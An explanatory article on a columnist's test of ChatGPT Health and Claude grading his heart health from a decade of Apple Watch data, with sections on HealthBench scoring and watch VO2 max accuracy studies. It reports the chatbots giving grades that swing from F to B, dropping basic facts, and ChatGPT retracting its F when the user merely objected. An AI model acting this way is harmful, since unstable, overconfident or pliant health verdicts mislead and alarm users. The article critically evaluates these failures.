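# The Washington Post test of ChatGPT Health and Claude on a decade of Apple Watch data

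## The two chatbots and the heart measurements they read

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, a new feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, but his doctor told him that his risk of a heart attack was low. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, graded him between C and B-.

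KFF Health News' *Viewpoints*, a digest of opinion pieces, dates Fowler's column to 26 January. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the full text, as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). Fowler handed over a record of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from Apple Health, the iPhone app that stores measurements from an Apple Watch and other sources.

ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write answers piece by piece using probabilities learned from a large amount of text. The models start a conversation without any information about the user's body. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* that some people had been uploading their own blood tests and scans. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered an ongoing connection to users' health data instead.

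### ChatGPT Health

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI announced the feature on 7 January as a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory and file storage. OpenAI first admitted a small group from a waitlist, all from outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and said it would use their experience to refine the product. It expected to open Health to everyone within weeks, but the general release, to adults in the United States, came on 23 July. Fowler therefore tested an early version, although OpenAI's head of health AI told Goldman that it followed about two years of groundwork.

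Users could connect medical records from US healthcare providers to ChatGPT Health, including lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. They could also connect Apple Health and commercial apps such as Function (lab tests) and MyFitnessPal (diet). OpenAI listed movement, sleep and activity patterns as examples of the data Apple Health would share. Fowler's connection also included his heart measurements.

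OpenAI wrote that Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care without replacing it. It also wrote that Health would help people "understand patterns over time", and that its testing had helped the model do well at tasks such as interpreting data from wearables. Fowler asked for a grade for his heart. A grade names no disease and prescribes nothing, so the disclaimer does not plainly rule it out, and someone who had just read about wearables and patterns over time would have good reason to ask for one. The waitlist has since ended, but OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page for the current version, repeats the disclaimer word for word.

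As evidence of the model's quality, OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, had given feedback on its answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI also said it had tested the model with HealthBench, its own benchmark, which scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote.

HealthBench is large. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, count 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, the model writes the next reply, and a grader checks that reply against the criteria for that conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who were testing their own company's medical assistant, set out the arithmetic. Every criterion carries between -10 and +10 points, and the score is

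$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0. One of their examples concerns a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving the dose of clotting factor, and it loses 10 if it never sends the user to emergency care. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but neither the dose nor the call for help. That makes 7 - 10 = -3 points out of a possible 25, and a score of 0.

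Another HealthBench example is closer to Fowler's case. A user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. An answer earns points for admitting uncertainty and recommending that the user see a professional. So HealthBench does reward a model for being no more definite than its information allows, which is what one would want from a chatbot asked to grade someone's heart health.

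It is much weaker evidence about a decade of watch data. The conversations average 107.5 words, and a quarter of them run to 18 words or fewer. Most are synthetic, and Liu and Liu note that they are too short to test how a model follows a patient over time. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark and compares the two, a single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades whether an answer meets each criterion, although OpenAI checked its grades against physicians'. A good score shows that a model writes sound replies to short health questions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can tell a change in the heart from a change in the sensor across millions of readings. OpenAI's announcement gave no separate result for that task.

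HealthBench also showed that models can be inconsistent. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the best models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than that average. A user who asks only once may get one of the bad answers.

OpenAI has since moved to newer models and a harder test. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) cites gains on HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases built on clinicians' queries. Such queries are, again, different from a layman asking how his heart is doing.

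### Claude and Apple Health

Anthropic's announcement came four days after OpenAI's. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reported it on 11 January. Much of it concerned hospitals, insurers and drug companies. Individuals could connect Claude to Function and to HealthEx, a startup that gathers a patient's records from different providers, and Anthropic promised connections to Apple Health and its Android counterpart the following week. On 20 January, a post from Claude's account, reproduced in Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* (2026), announced that all four were available in beta. Only US subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans could use them. Fowler's column appeared six days later, so he probably tested Claude within days of the connection's release.

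Anthropic's stated purposes for Claude were close to OpenAI's for ChatGPT Health. Anthropic said Claude could "detect patterns across fitness and health metrics", summarize a user's medical records, explain test results in plain language and suggest questions for a doctor. It had designed Claude to add disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and refer users to professionals for personal guidance. MacRumors noted in *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* that both companies ruled out using the tools for diagnosis.

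Anthropic did not build a health model for this. "These are not new models or even new products", its head of biology and life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*; the company was announcing a set of connectors. (The same article also lists "models trained specifically for healthcare" among the features, which is hard to square with his remark. Anthropic's reply to Fowler supports Kauderer-Abrams: there is no separate health-tuned version of Claude.)

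A connector lets an existing model fetch data from another source. With HealthEx, according to Kahn, Claude responds to a user's question by requesting the categories of record most likely to matter, such as recent lab reports or medications, and writes its answer from what comes back. If it is unclear what is relevant, Claude can ask the user whether to look further. Claude therefore works from only part of the record, and a poor selection can lead to a bad answer even when the full record contains the right information.

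OpenAI described somewhat more tailoring. It said it had used its work with physicians to develop the model behind Health, and one of its vice presidents told Fowler that the product used custom code to organise personal health data and put it in context. But neither company described a model trained on watch data paired with records of whether the wearers later developed heart disease, and both relied on a general model to interpret the numbers sensibly.

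### The heart measurements

The numbers themselves differ a good deal in how directly anyone has measured them.

**Resting heart rate** is the number of times a person's heart beats per minute at rest. A lower rate usually goes with a fitter heart. An Apple Watch detects heartbeats with light, as Apple (2024) explains in its technical paper on the watch. Lamps on the back of the watch shine green or infrared light into the wrist, and sensors next to them measure the light that returns. Each beat brings more blood into the wrist, which absorbs more of the light, so the watch counts beats by counting dips in the returning signal. Through the day it tries to record a heart rate every five minutes, but only while the wearer keeps still. The software then uses readings from the least active parts of the day, excluding sleep, to estimate the wearer's lowest heart rate while awake and at rest. Apple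 Health stores one such estimate a day. It is a less direct measurement than the pulse because it depends on Apple's rules for what counts as rest.

**Heart-rate variability** describes how much the time between successive heartbeats varies. A heart that beats exactly every 1,000 milliseconds and one that alternates between gaps of 950 and 1,050 both beat 60 times a minute, but the first has a variability of zero and the second has a variability of 50 milliseconds. These figures use Apple's statistic, the standard deviation of the gaps between normal beats (roughly, their typical distance from the average gap). The watch detects individual beats with its green light and calculates the statistic from them, after trying to discard irregular beats. At the default setting, it attempts a recording every four hours, or about six times a day, and only if the wearer is still. Turning on alerts for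 irregular rhythms doubles that number.

**VO2 max** is the most oxygen a person can use in hard exercise, measured in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. Someone who weighs 80 kilograms and has a VO2 max of 40 can use 3.2 litres of oxygen a minute at full effort. A laboratory measures it with a treadmill and a mask that captures the person's breath, but a watch has to estimate it. Apple's *Track your cardio fitness levels* lists the inputs as how hard the heart works during outdoor walks, runs and hikes, together with the wearer's age, sex, weight, height and any medication that affects heart rate. Indoor workouts do not count, so someone who trains hard on a rowing machine but only strolls outdoors gets an estimate based on the strolls. The wearer supplies some of the inputs, so the recorded weight may be years out of date, and a drug that lowers heart rate can make the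 estimate too high.

VO2 max is the least directly measured of the heart metrics in Fowler's watch data, and it weighed heavily in the bad grade ChatGPT gave him.

**Lipoprotein(a)** is a particle in the blood that carries cholesterol. People largely inherit their level of it, and a high level raises the risk of heart disease. Measuring lipoprotein(a) or ordinary cholesterol requires a blood test, and a chatbot has access to the results only if the user connects medical records or uploads them. Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a) when he decided to look more closely at Fowler's heart.

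### Validity and repeatability

In his column, Fowler complains that the F was wrong and that the grade kept changing. The first complaint is about validity, or whether a score measures what its maker says it measures. The second is about repeatability, or whether the same question about the same data gets the same answer.

A bathroom scale shows the difference between repeatability and accuracy. A man who weighs 72 kilograms has an old scale that reads 77 every time, so it is perfectly repeatable but wrong. His new scale reads 70, 78, 66 and 74 within a minute. Those readings average 72, but no single one is worth much. He can get a better estimate from the new scale by averaging many readings, but averaging won't remove the old scale's 5-kilogram error.

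The two faults also require different checks. He can find the new scale's fault by stepping on it twice, and anyone can check a chatbot's heart grade the same way by asking again, as Fowler did. To find the old scale's fault, he needs to compare it with something else, such as a second scale he has reason to trust. For a heart grade, the comparison might be a doctor's estimate of risk or, better, a record of who later had a heart attack.

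Unlike a kilogram, a C for heart health has no standard definition. It could compare a man with others his age, with an ideal, or with himself ten years earlier, and the same data might earn a different grade under each comparison. Some of the variation in grades could therefore come from a chatbot answering a slightly different question each time, though knowing that would be little help to someone who gets an F.

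Poor repeatability is evidence of poor validity, because an F and a B cannot both be right if the data and the meaning of the grade stay the same. But a chatbot that answered D every time might still be wrong about the heart. The error can also come from the watch. If it puts a man's VO2 max too low, even a chatbot that reads the number correctly will grade him too harshly.

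## What the columnist asked and what the chatbots answered

Fowler's column, like a medical case report, describes one person's experience. He asked ChatGPT Health and then Claude a series of questions, changing both the wording and the data along the way, so the order matters. He asked all of his ChatGPT questions in the 19 days between the product's announcement and the column's publication. The table is based on the text in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

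| Chatbot | What Fowler asked for | Data connected | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Recommendations and any red flags | Apple Health | A rise in resting heart rate to raise with his doctor; praise for sleep and activity |
| ChatGPT Health | "Simple scores" for heart health and longevity | Apple Health | F |
| ChatGPT Health | An A-to-F score for his cardiovascular health over the decade | Apple Health and medical records | D |
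| ChatGPT Health | The heart and longevity grade again | Probably both | C |
| ChatGPT Health | The same, repeatedly | Probably both | Between F and B |
| Claude | A grade for his heart health | Apple Health | C, with a D+ for VO2 max |
| Claude | The same, repeatedly | Apple Health | Between C and B- |

"Probably" marks an inference, because Fowler never lists the data ChatGPT had each time he repeated the question. The inference is based on his having connected his medical records before he began repeating it, and on his complaint that ChatGPT sometimes left out blood tests it had access to.

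### From a mild warning to an F

Fowler began with an open question, asking ChatGPT for recommendations and any red flags. It advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, and it praised his sleep and activity. OpenAI had said the product would help people prepare for medical conversations, and this answer more or less did that. (Even here the evidence was shaky: when Fowler later had ChatGPT chart his heart rate over the decade, he saw big swings whenever he had switched to a new watch.)

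Next he typed "give me simple scores for heart health and longevity", and ChatGPT gave him an F. On the American school scale, A is the best grade, D is the lowest pass and F is a fail. His data had not changed since the first question, but to give a single grade ChatGPT had to decide how much each number counted, instead of listing worrying and reassuring numbers for the reader to weigh. Fowler's request gave no guidance on how to do that.

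The request as Fowler quotes it doesn't mention letters either. If that was the whole prompt, ChatGPT chose the school scale itself and could as easily have answered "6 out of 10" or "about average". MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives a longer prompt for the F, in which Fowler asked for a score from A to F, "including component scores and an overall evaluation of my longevity". The column links nearly the same opening words to the later D. Either MedCity News matched the prompt to the wrong grade or Fowler shortened his prompts for print. The difference matters a little, because asking for a letter rules out most of the gentler answers.

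Fowler objected, asking, "You really think my heart health and longevity deserve failing grades?" ChatGPT replied "Short answer: no" and apologised for the harsh letter grades, which it described as "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". It offered to give him a more useful score if he connected the records from his doctor's office.

Fowler's objection contained no new fact about his heart, so the reply cannot have been a correction based on better evidence. If the F was only a rough reading of watch data, he needed to know that when he got it. The column does not print the full answer, and OpenAI says its product includes disclaimers where they are relevant, so some warning may have come with the grade, but Fowler still, as he puts it, freaked out and went for a run.

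He connected the records and asked for a score again, this time specifying a grade from A to F for the whole decade. The grade rose to a D.

By then ChatGPT had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it still based much of its negative assessment on the watch's estimate of VO2 max and also stressed heart-rate variability. This undercuts its explanation that it gave the F because it had only device data.

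### The repeated questions

Fowler later asked for the heart and longevity grade again and got a C. He kept asking, and the grade moved between F and B. He does not say how many times he asked, or make clear whether he got a second F or was counting the first.

The repeats also make the earlier rise from F to D hard to interpret. If the grade could move across several letters with the medical records already connected, a rise of one letter might have happened without them, although at the time it looked like an effect of the records, as ChatGPT had promised.

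Claude's grades varied less than ChatGPT's, ranging from C to B-. Fowler found the C less alarming than the F, but he did not think Claude had done the job much better. Claude gave his VO2 max a D+ but, in his view, was not critical enough of the estimate. It also relied on some of the same analysis that Topol had objected to in ChatGPT's report.

Claude's narrower range is some evidence that it was more consistent than ChatGPT Health, but the evidence is weaker because Fowler didn't report how many times he asked each chatbot. A range can only stay the same or widen with more attempts, so a chatbot he asked four times would tend to look more consistent than one he asked fifteen times, even if both were equally erratic.

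Fowler also found that ChatGPT kept losing track of basic facts between conversations, including his gender, his age and some recent vital signs (measurements such as blood pressure and pulse). It used his recent blood tests in some conversations but not in others. These lapses may be more serious than the changing letter grades. What counts as a good VO2 max depends heavily on age and sex, so a number that is poor for a man of 30 can be respectable for a man of 60. Without those two facts, ChatGPT has no basis for judging the number. The column doesn't match the lapses to particular grades, though, so readers can't tell whether the worst grades came from the conversations with the most missing information.

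Fowler did like using ChatGPT Health to plot his watch data, and one of those plots let him spot the swings between watches. He also liked asking narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. A chatbot can answer that kind of question by comparing total steps before and after a date, without anyone having to decide what a healthy heart is. A user who doubts the result can look at the chart.

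### What the doctors and the companies said

Fowler sent ChatGPT's report to his own doctor and asked whether he was an F. The doctor said no. He considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't cover an additional fitness test to disprove the chatbot. The column doesn't give a percentage for that risk or the blood pressure and cholesterol values behind it, so readers can't check his judgment. The doctor then ordered a lipoprotein(a) test, which neither chatbot had mentioned.

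The second opinion came from Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who specialises in longevity and the use of AI in medicine. "It's baseless," he said of the results. "This is not ready for any medical advice." He particularly objected to how heavily ChatGPT had weighted heart-rate variability, a noisy measurement: "You sure don't want to go with that as your main driver." He called the changing grades "totally unacceptable". MedCity News describes Topol as a champion of doctors adopting new tools, and he told Fowler he had expected something much more sophisticated.

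According to MedCity News, both doctors found Fowler to be quite healthy, but the column supports this only for his own doctor. Topol's quoted remarks are about the analysis, and a baseless analysis can still produce a correct grade by luck. The evidence that the F was wrong about Fowler's heart therefore comes only from his own doctor, and the criticism of the reasoning behind it comes mainly from Topol. Both doctors knew that a chatbot had produced the grade when they gave their opinions. A stricter test would have asked a cardiologist to judge ChatGPT's report mixed in with doctors' reports, all unlabeled.

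Topol worried that healthy people might get "really spooked" and that unhealthy people might get a "false sense that everything they're doing is great". If Fowler's doctor is right that he is a low-risk patient, his test could reveal only the first kind of harm. Testing for the second would require data from someone at high risk, to see whether ChatGPT would give that person a B.

Fowler himself objected to the chatbots grading him at all. He asked why they didn't decline if they couldn't do it accurately. They did decline to estimate the age at which he might die. But ChatGPT had just graded him on "longevity", and it is hard to see what that grade could mean other than a rough estimate of how long he would live.

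OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make responses more stable before opening the product beyond the waitlist.

OpenAI's failure to reproduce the swings is hard to weigh because the column doesn't report whose data OpenAI used, how many times it tried or whether it ran the same version. Someone whose measurements were all plainly good might get a steady B from the same system that gave Fowler such varied grades. OpenAI's suggested explanation also seems too small for the effect. A slight change in weighting could raise a borderline C to a B-, but Fowler's grades ranged from F to B, so either the weighting changed a good deal or something else was also involved.

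Anthropic did not dispute Fowler's results. It said that chatbots' outputs inherently vary, which is true, and that Claude could offer only general context for health data, not personalised clinical analysis. That second claim is hard to reconcile with Claude giving Fowler a D+ for his VO2 max.

Both companies repeated that their products were not designed for clinical assessments. They said the products were meant to help users prepare for a doctor's appointment or get advice on a workout routine. Fowler answered that he had asked only how he was doing, not whether he had heart disease. Apple said it had not worked directly with either company on these products.

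The column discloses that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from the Post's journalism when users asked relevant questions. OpenAI had similar arrangements with more than 20 other publishers. The deal covers news in search results, not health data. Any incentive it gives the Post would be to go easy on OpenAI, but the column does not. Fowler also treats Anthropic's Claude, the main rival in the test, as only somewhat less bad than ChatGPT.

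### What a test on one man can show

Doctors have debated the value of single case reports for decades. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014) reviews that debate and puts the detection of new problems first among their merits. Its best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women. The first published warning from a doctor that it caused severe abnormalities in newborns was a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961. The letter could not prove the link, but other doctors learned from it what to look for.

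Fowler's column is good evidence of the same limited kind. One person's results are enough to show that ChatGPT Health could give the same person very different grades within a few days. The finding doesn't depend on his doctor's opinion, and new data can't explain much of it, since a few extra days hardly change a ten-year record.

How often it happens is another matter. As Nissen and Wynn put it, a case report supplies a numerator without a denominator. Fowler's column is missing two denominators, the number of other people who asked for a heart grade and the number of times he asked himself. The second one matters more than it may seem. Suppose that each time he asks, ChatGPT has a fixed probability *p* of answering F, whatever it answered before. The chance that he sees at least one F in *n* attempts is

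$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each request has a 10% chance of producing an F, Fowler has a 41% chance of seeing at least one F in five attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. Someone who keeps asking will probably get an F eventually, even if most users who ask once would not. But Fowler got his F the first time he asked for a grade, which would have been unlikely if Fs were very rare for data like his.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's attempt to reproduce the swings. If *p* is 10% and OpenAI asked ten times, it would have had about a 35% chance of seeing no F, so OpenAI and Fowler could both have reported accurately what they saw.

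A single case is also poor at identifying causes. Fowler changed both the data and the wording between the F and the D, and the grades were unstable anyway. In *The value of case reports*, a paper on veterinary neurology, Santifort, Gutierrez-Quintana and colleagues (2025) describe a better design for one person, the "N-of-1" trial, in which a single patient switches between treatments, such as a drug and a placebo. They think it may be among the most reliable ways to find out what works for that patient. Fowler could have done something similar in an afternoon by using the same wording in a new conversation each time, asking ten times with only the watch data connected and ten times with the records added, in mixed order. If the grades were clearly higher with the records, the records would be the likely reason, but the test would not show how anyone else's grades would change.

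*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should report when they test chatbots on health advice. The list includes the exact model version, the prompts, the date and place of each query, whether each prompt went into a separate chat, every answer in full, and the standard that defines a good answer. It also includes how the investigators chose the number of answers to collect and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. Fowler's column names the products but not the model versions, and it quotes only some prompts and a few fragments of the answers. It publishes no transcripts and no raw values for VO2 max, heart-rate variability or resting heart rate, so an outside cardiologist cannot grade his heart health independently. It also omits the dates of the queries, so nobody can rule out that OpenAI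 changed its test product between questions.

It would be unfair to hold a newspaper column to a standard that many scientific papers miss. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice, all published within a year of ChatGPT's release, and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Fowler asked the same question more than once, which is useful and easy for a tester to skip.

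Selection may also affect which results get published. Medical journals prefer successes, and Nissen and Wynn cite an analysis in which only 5% of *The Lancet*'s case reports described a treatment that failed. A consumer columnist like Fowler has the opposite incentive, since a sensible C that never changed would have been less interesting to write about. But his record suggests that he does print good results. A few months earlier, for *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, he picked a dozen real health conversations from 47,000 that the Post had collected and asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to score ChatGPT's answers. Wachter gave four answers a perfect 10 and failed four others, and his overall score was 6.5 out of 10.

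That earlier article is also relevant to the heart grades. In one of the conversations, a user asked about suicidal feelings. When Fowler repeatedly asked the latest ChatGPT the same question in November 2025, it only sometimes added a crisis line or similar support. He had therefore already seen its health answers change when he repeated a question, even without watch data to misread. Wachter's main criticism was that ChatGPT seldom answers a question with a question, as a doctor does. The column on the watch data doesn't mention ChatGPT asking any such question before it gave Fowler an F. It could have asked what he wanted the grade to measure, or whether he had changed watches.

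News sites and an incident database soon repeated the column's findings, some more firmly than the column had. Fowler wrote that the swings in his resting heart rate suggested that his watches may not have measured it the same way. 9to5Mac's *Apple Watch user gave ChatGPT Health his data, with troubling results* says the changes "weren't true changes". MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* credits Topol with the argument that chatbots which can't assess health data shouldn't offer grades, but Fowler makes that argument in the column. The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, refers to "AI-generated diagnoses", though the column reports no diagnosis by either chatbot. Nissen and Wynn warn that a vivid case tempts readers to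 conclude more than it supports. Someone who read all of these reports might also think that several people had run the test, but every report relies on Fowler's account.

A more favorable account of ChatGPT Health came the day after the column appeared. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, told a conference about her 27-year-old daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease. According to MedCity News, a clinical trial had turned the daughter down because her records listed ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. She uploaded the records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find her another trial. It returned the same trial and suggested that she had a different, milder form of colitis, which would not exclude her. It also found a note in an old tonsil biopsy recommending a check for autoimmune disease. Gleason said everyone had missed the note in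 the more than a year it took to get a diagnosis.

Gleason's account, like Fowler's, is a single case, and she told it second-hand. The two accounts don't contradict each other. To answer her daughter's question, ChatGPT had to find particular statements in written records. That task is closer to the narrow questions that worked for Fowler than to his request for a grade. A doctor can also check a biopsy note by reading it. MedCity News does not report whether the trial's doctors agreed about the colitis.

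## How accurately an Apple Watch measures fitness and heart rate

Fowler's Apple Watch estimated his VO2 max from ordinary walks and runs. The estimate weighed heavily in ChatGPT's D, and Claude gave it a D+, so the meaning of both grades depends partly on how accurate it was. Nobody can tell that from the estimate alone, but researchers have tested the Apple Watch against laboratory equipment. They found that it measures resting heart rate well, but its VO2 max estimates can be far off for an individual, and its heart-rate variability readings are even noisier.

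### How a walk becomes a VO2 max

The watch estimates the wearer's maximum oxygen use from heart rate and pace instead of measuring it directly. The estimate relies on heart rate and oxygen use rising together, roughly in a straight line, as a person works harder. Given the approximate oxygen use at a certain pace and the wearer's heart rate at that pace, the watch can extend the line to the wearer's maximum heart rate and read off the oxygen use there.

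According to Apple's paper on its method (Apple, 2021), an outdoor workout counts toward the fitness estimate only if the GPS signal is good, the ground slopes less than 5%, and the effort raises the heart rate by about 30% of the gap between its resting and maximum values. The first workout never produces an estimate. The method also requires a maximum heart rate, which the watch has to estimate because hardly anyone reaches it on a walk.

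A simplified version of the arithmetic shows where errors come from. Take a man of 50 whose heart beats 60 times a minute at rest, when he uses 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute. A brisk walk takes 13.5 and raises his heart rate to 95. A common rule of thumb, 220 minus age, puts his maximum at 170. His VO2 max is then

$$3.5+\frac{13.5-3.5}{95-60}\times(170-60)\approx 34.9$$

If he takes the same walk on a hot day and his heart rate reaches 105, the formula gives 27.9, seven points lower, even though his fitness hasn't changed. If his true maximum heart rate is 180, which is quite possible at 50, the cool-day result should be 37.8, three points higher than the formula gives. The walk covers only 35 of the 110 beats between his resting rate and estimated maximum, so the rest of the line is extrapolated.

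Apple's actual algorithm, which it has not published, is more complex and uses motion sensors and a barometer as well as heart rate and GPS. But Apple warns that heat, caffeine, dehydration, a heavy backpack or walking on sand can make an estimate too low, as the simple formula would predict.

Measuring VO2 max in a laboratory requires a person to exercise to their limit. In *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements*, Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues (2025) had volunteers run on a treadmill at a constant speed of between 8 and 13 kilometres an hour. After three minutes on the flat, the treadmill became 2.5% steeper every two minutes. Equipment connected to a breathing mask measured the oxygen each runner consumed, and the highest 30-second average counted as the VO2 max. To confirm that a runner had reached it, the researchers required at least two of four signs, which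 included a heart rate within ten beats a minute of the predicted maximum and oxygen use that levelled off while the work kept getting harder.

Even this test has an error of around 5%. It also takes trained staff, space and expensive equipment, and according to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, doctors rarely use it even in medical assessments. Fowler's doctor didn't expect insurance to pay for a fitness test, so nobody knows what Fowler would have scored.

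### Tests against the laboratory

Lambe and colleagues recruited 30 healthy adults in Dublin between December 2023 and July 2024. Most wore an Apple Watch Series 9 or Ultra 2, and each used the watch outdoors until it produced an estimate of their VO2 max. Two people failed to reach a true maximum on the treadmill. The other 28 averaged 49.35 millilitres per kilogram per minute in the laboratory and 43.27 on the watch, an average shortfall of 6.07.

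The errors varied widely around that average. The limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between the two methods, ran from 6.11 points too high to 18.26 points too low on the watch. Adding six points to every reading would correct the group's average but leave many individual readings far off.

Fowler wrote in his column, as The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it, that independent researchers had found the estimates could run low "by an average of 13%". That number probably comes from the study's mean absolute percentage error of 13.31%, which is the average size of the errors as a percentage of the true value, whether the readings were too high or too low. The estimates averaged about 12% below the laboratory mean. The distinction hardly matters for these volunteers because nearly all of the error was underestimation. The published averages imply that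 the underestimates totaled about 182 points across the 28 people and the overestimates only about 12.

It matters more for anyone unlike the volunteers, whose average age was 32. By the standards of FRIEND, a registry of laboratory fitness tests, 21 of the 30 recruits had "superior" or "excellent" fitness, eight had "good" fitness and one had "fair" fitness.

An earlier test suggested that the error depends on fitness. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* (Caserman, Yum and colleagues, 2024) compared the Series 7 with a laboratory test in 19 people. The watch read 4.51 points low overall. The five fittest people averaged 54.7 in the laboratory and 42.7 on the watch, which was 12 points low. The three least fit averaged 35.1 in the laboratory and 38.9 on the watch, which was 3.8 points high. The gap between the two groups was therefore nearly 20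 points in the laboratory but less than 4 on the watch.

An estimate that stays too close to the average for someone's age and sex would produce this pattern. But part of the pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers sorted people by their laboratory results. Anyone who had an unusually good day in the laboratory was more likely to land in the top group and make the watch's estimate look too low. The study also had only three unfit people. The volunteers did the laboratory test on an exercise bike, on which most people reach a lower VO2 max than on a treadmill, so the watch's true shortfall may have been larger than it seemed.

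*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the treadmill results hardly changed with a newer watch. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 35, who were even younger, averaging 22.7 years. The watch underestimated VO2 max by 6.25 points, with a mean absolute percentage error of 13.2%.

In that study, the watch's estimates were too low by an average of 3.82 points for men and 8.55 for women. For the ten less fit people, in the 70th percentile or below, they were too low by only 2.41 points on average, a result consistent with a true average error of zero. The women in the sample were also fitter than the men, so it is hard to say whether sex or fitness mattered, and the researchers treat these comparisons as ideas for later studies. They are still a reason not to adjust every Apple Watch reading by 13% in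 either direction, because the average error could be much smaller for a man of middling fitness.

### Apple's own validation

Apple told Fowler that its cardio fitness measures had been validated. Its 2021 paper describes the evidence, a study of 221 people whose data Apple had not used to design the algorithm. The watch overestimated VO2 max by 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The Skeptical Cardiologist's *What’s the Most Useful Method for Estimating Your Cardiorespiratory Fitness* (2022) quotes Apple's conclusion that the estimate is "accurate and reliable relative to commonly used methods of measuring VO2 max".

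The "commonly used methods" that served as Apple's reference estimated VO2 max instead of measuring it directly. Apple took heart rate and oxygen use from the easier part of an exercise test and extended the line to the maximum heart rate predicted from the person's age. If the watch relies on a similar prediction, the two methods share an error that the comparison cannot reveal, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. In the example of the man of 50, a watch and a reference that both assumed a maximum heart rate of 170 would agree on 34.9, and both would miss the true 37.8. The Skeptical Cardiologist similarly found that his watch's estimate of his VO2 max was almost the same as the 36.45 he had calculated with an equation.

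One strength of Apple's study is that its volunteers were much more like the people who worry about their hearts than the Dublin students were. They were 55 on average, many had health problems, and 11% had coronary heart disease. They also wore the watch for about 390 days on average, compared with 5 to 10 days for those who borrowed one in the first Dublin study. Apple says accuracy improves with more outdoor walks. Caserman and colleagues, who used only one walk and one run, accept that longer wear might have reduced their error and that their results do not contradict Apple's claim. Fowler had worn a watch for years, so his case is closer to Apple's study in this respect.

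In all four comparisons in the table, a minus sign means the watch read too low. The ranges for Apple and the Series 7 are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Study | Watch | People | Reference | Average error, points | Range for about 95% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Series 4 | 221 | Projection from easier exercise | +1.4 | -7.8 to +10.6 |
| Caserman and colleagues | Series 7 | 19 | Exercise bike | -4.5 | -19.8 to +10.8 |
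| Lambe and colleagues | Mostly Series 9 and Ultra 2 | 28 | Treadmill | -6.1 | -18.3 to +6.1 |
| Lambe and colleagues | Series 10 | 35 | Treadmill | -6.3 | -18.2 to +5.7 |

The average error differs between the studies, and the volunteers' fitness may explain much of the difference. Apple's volunteers averaged about 30 in the reference test, while the Dublin groups averaged about 50. In all four studies, the error varies widely from person to person. Even by Apple's figures, the error for one person can be eight points in one direction or more than ten in the other.

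Other methods of estimating VO2 max are also imprecise. Clinics often estimate it from moderate exercise, such as a step test, and Lambe and colleagues cite limits of agreement of roughly 11 points either way for such methods. They judge the watch to be closer to these tests than to the full laboratory measurement, which is compatible with Apple's wording. The watch's estimate is decent by the standard of these tests.

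### What a reading of 40 could mean

Suppose the watch shows a VO2 max of 40. If the errors are like those in the first Dublin study, the laboratory value could be anywhere from about 34 to about 58, because

$$40-6.11=33.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 40+18.26=58.26$$

The midpoint of that range is 46. Apple's figures would give a range of about 29 to 48, with a midpoint of 38.6. Which range applies depends on how fit the wearer is, which is what the watch is supposed to measure.

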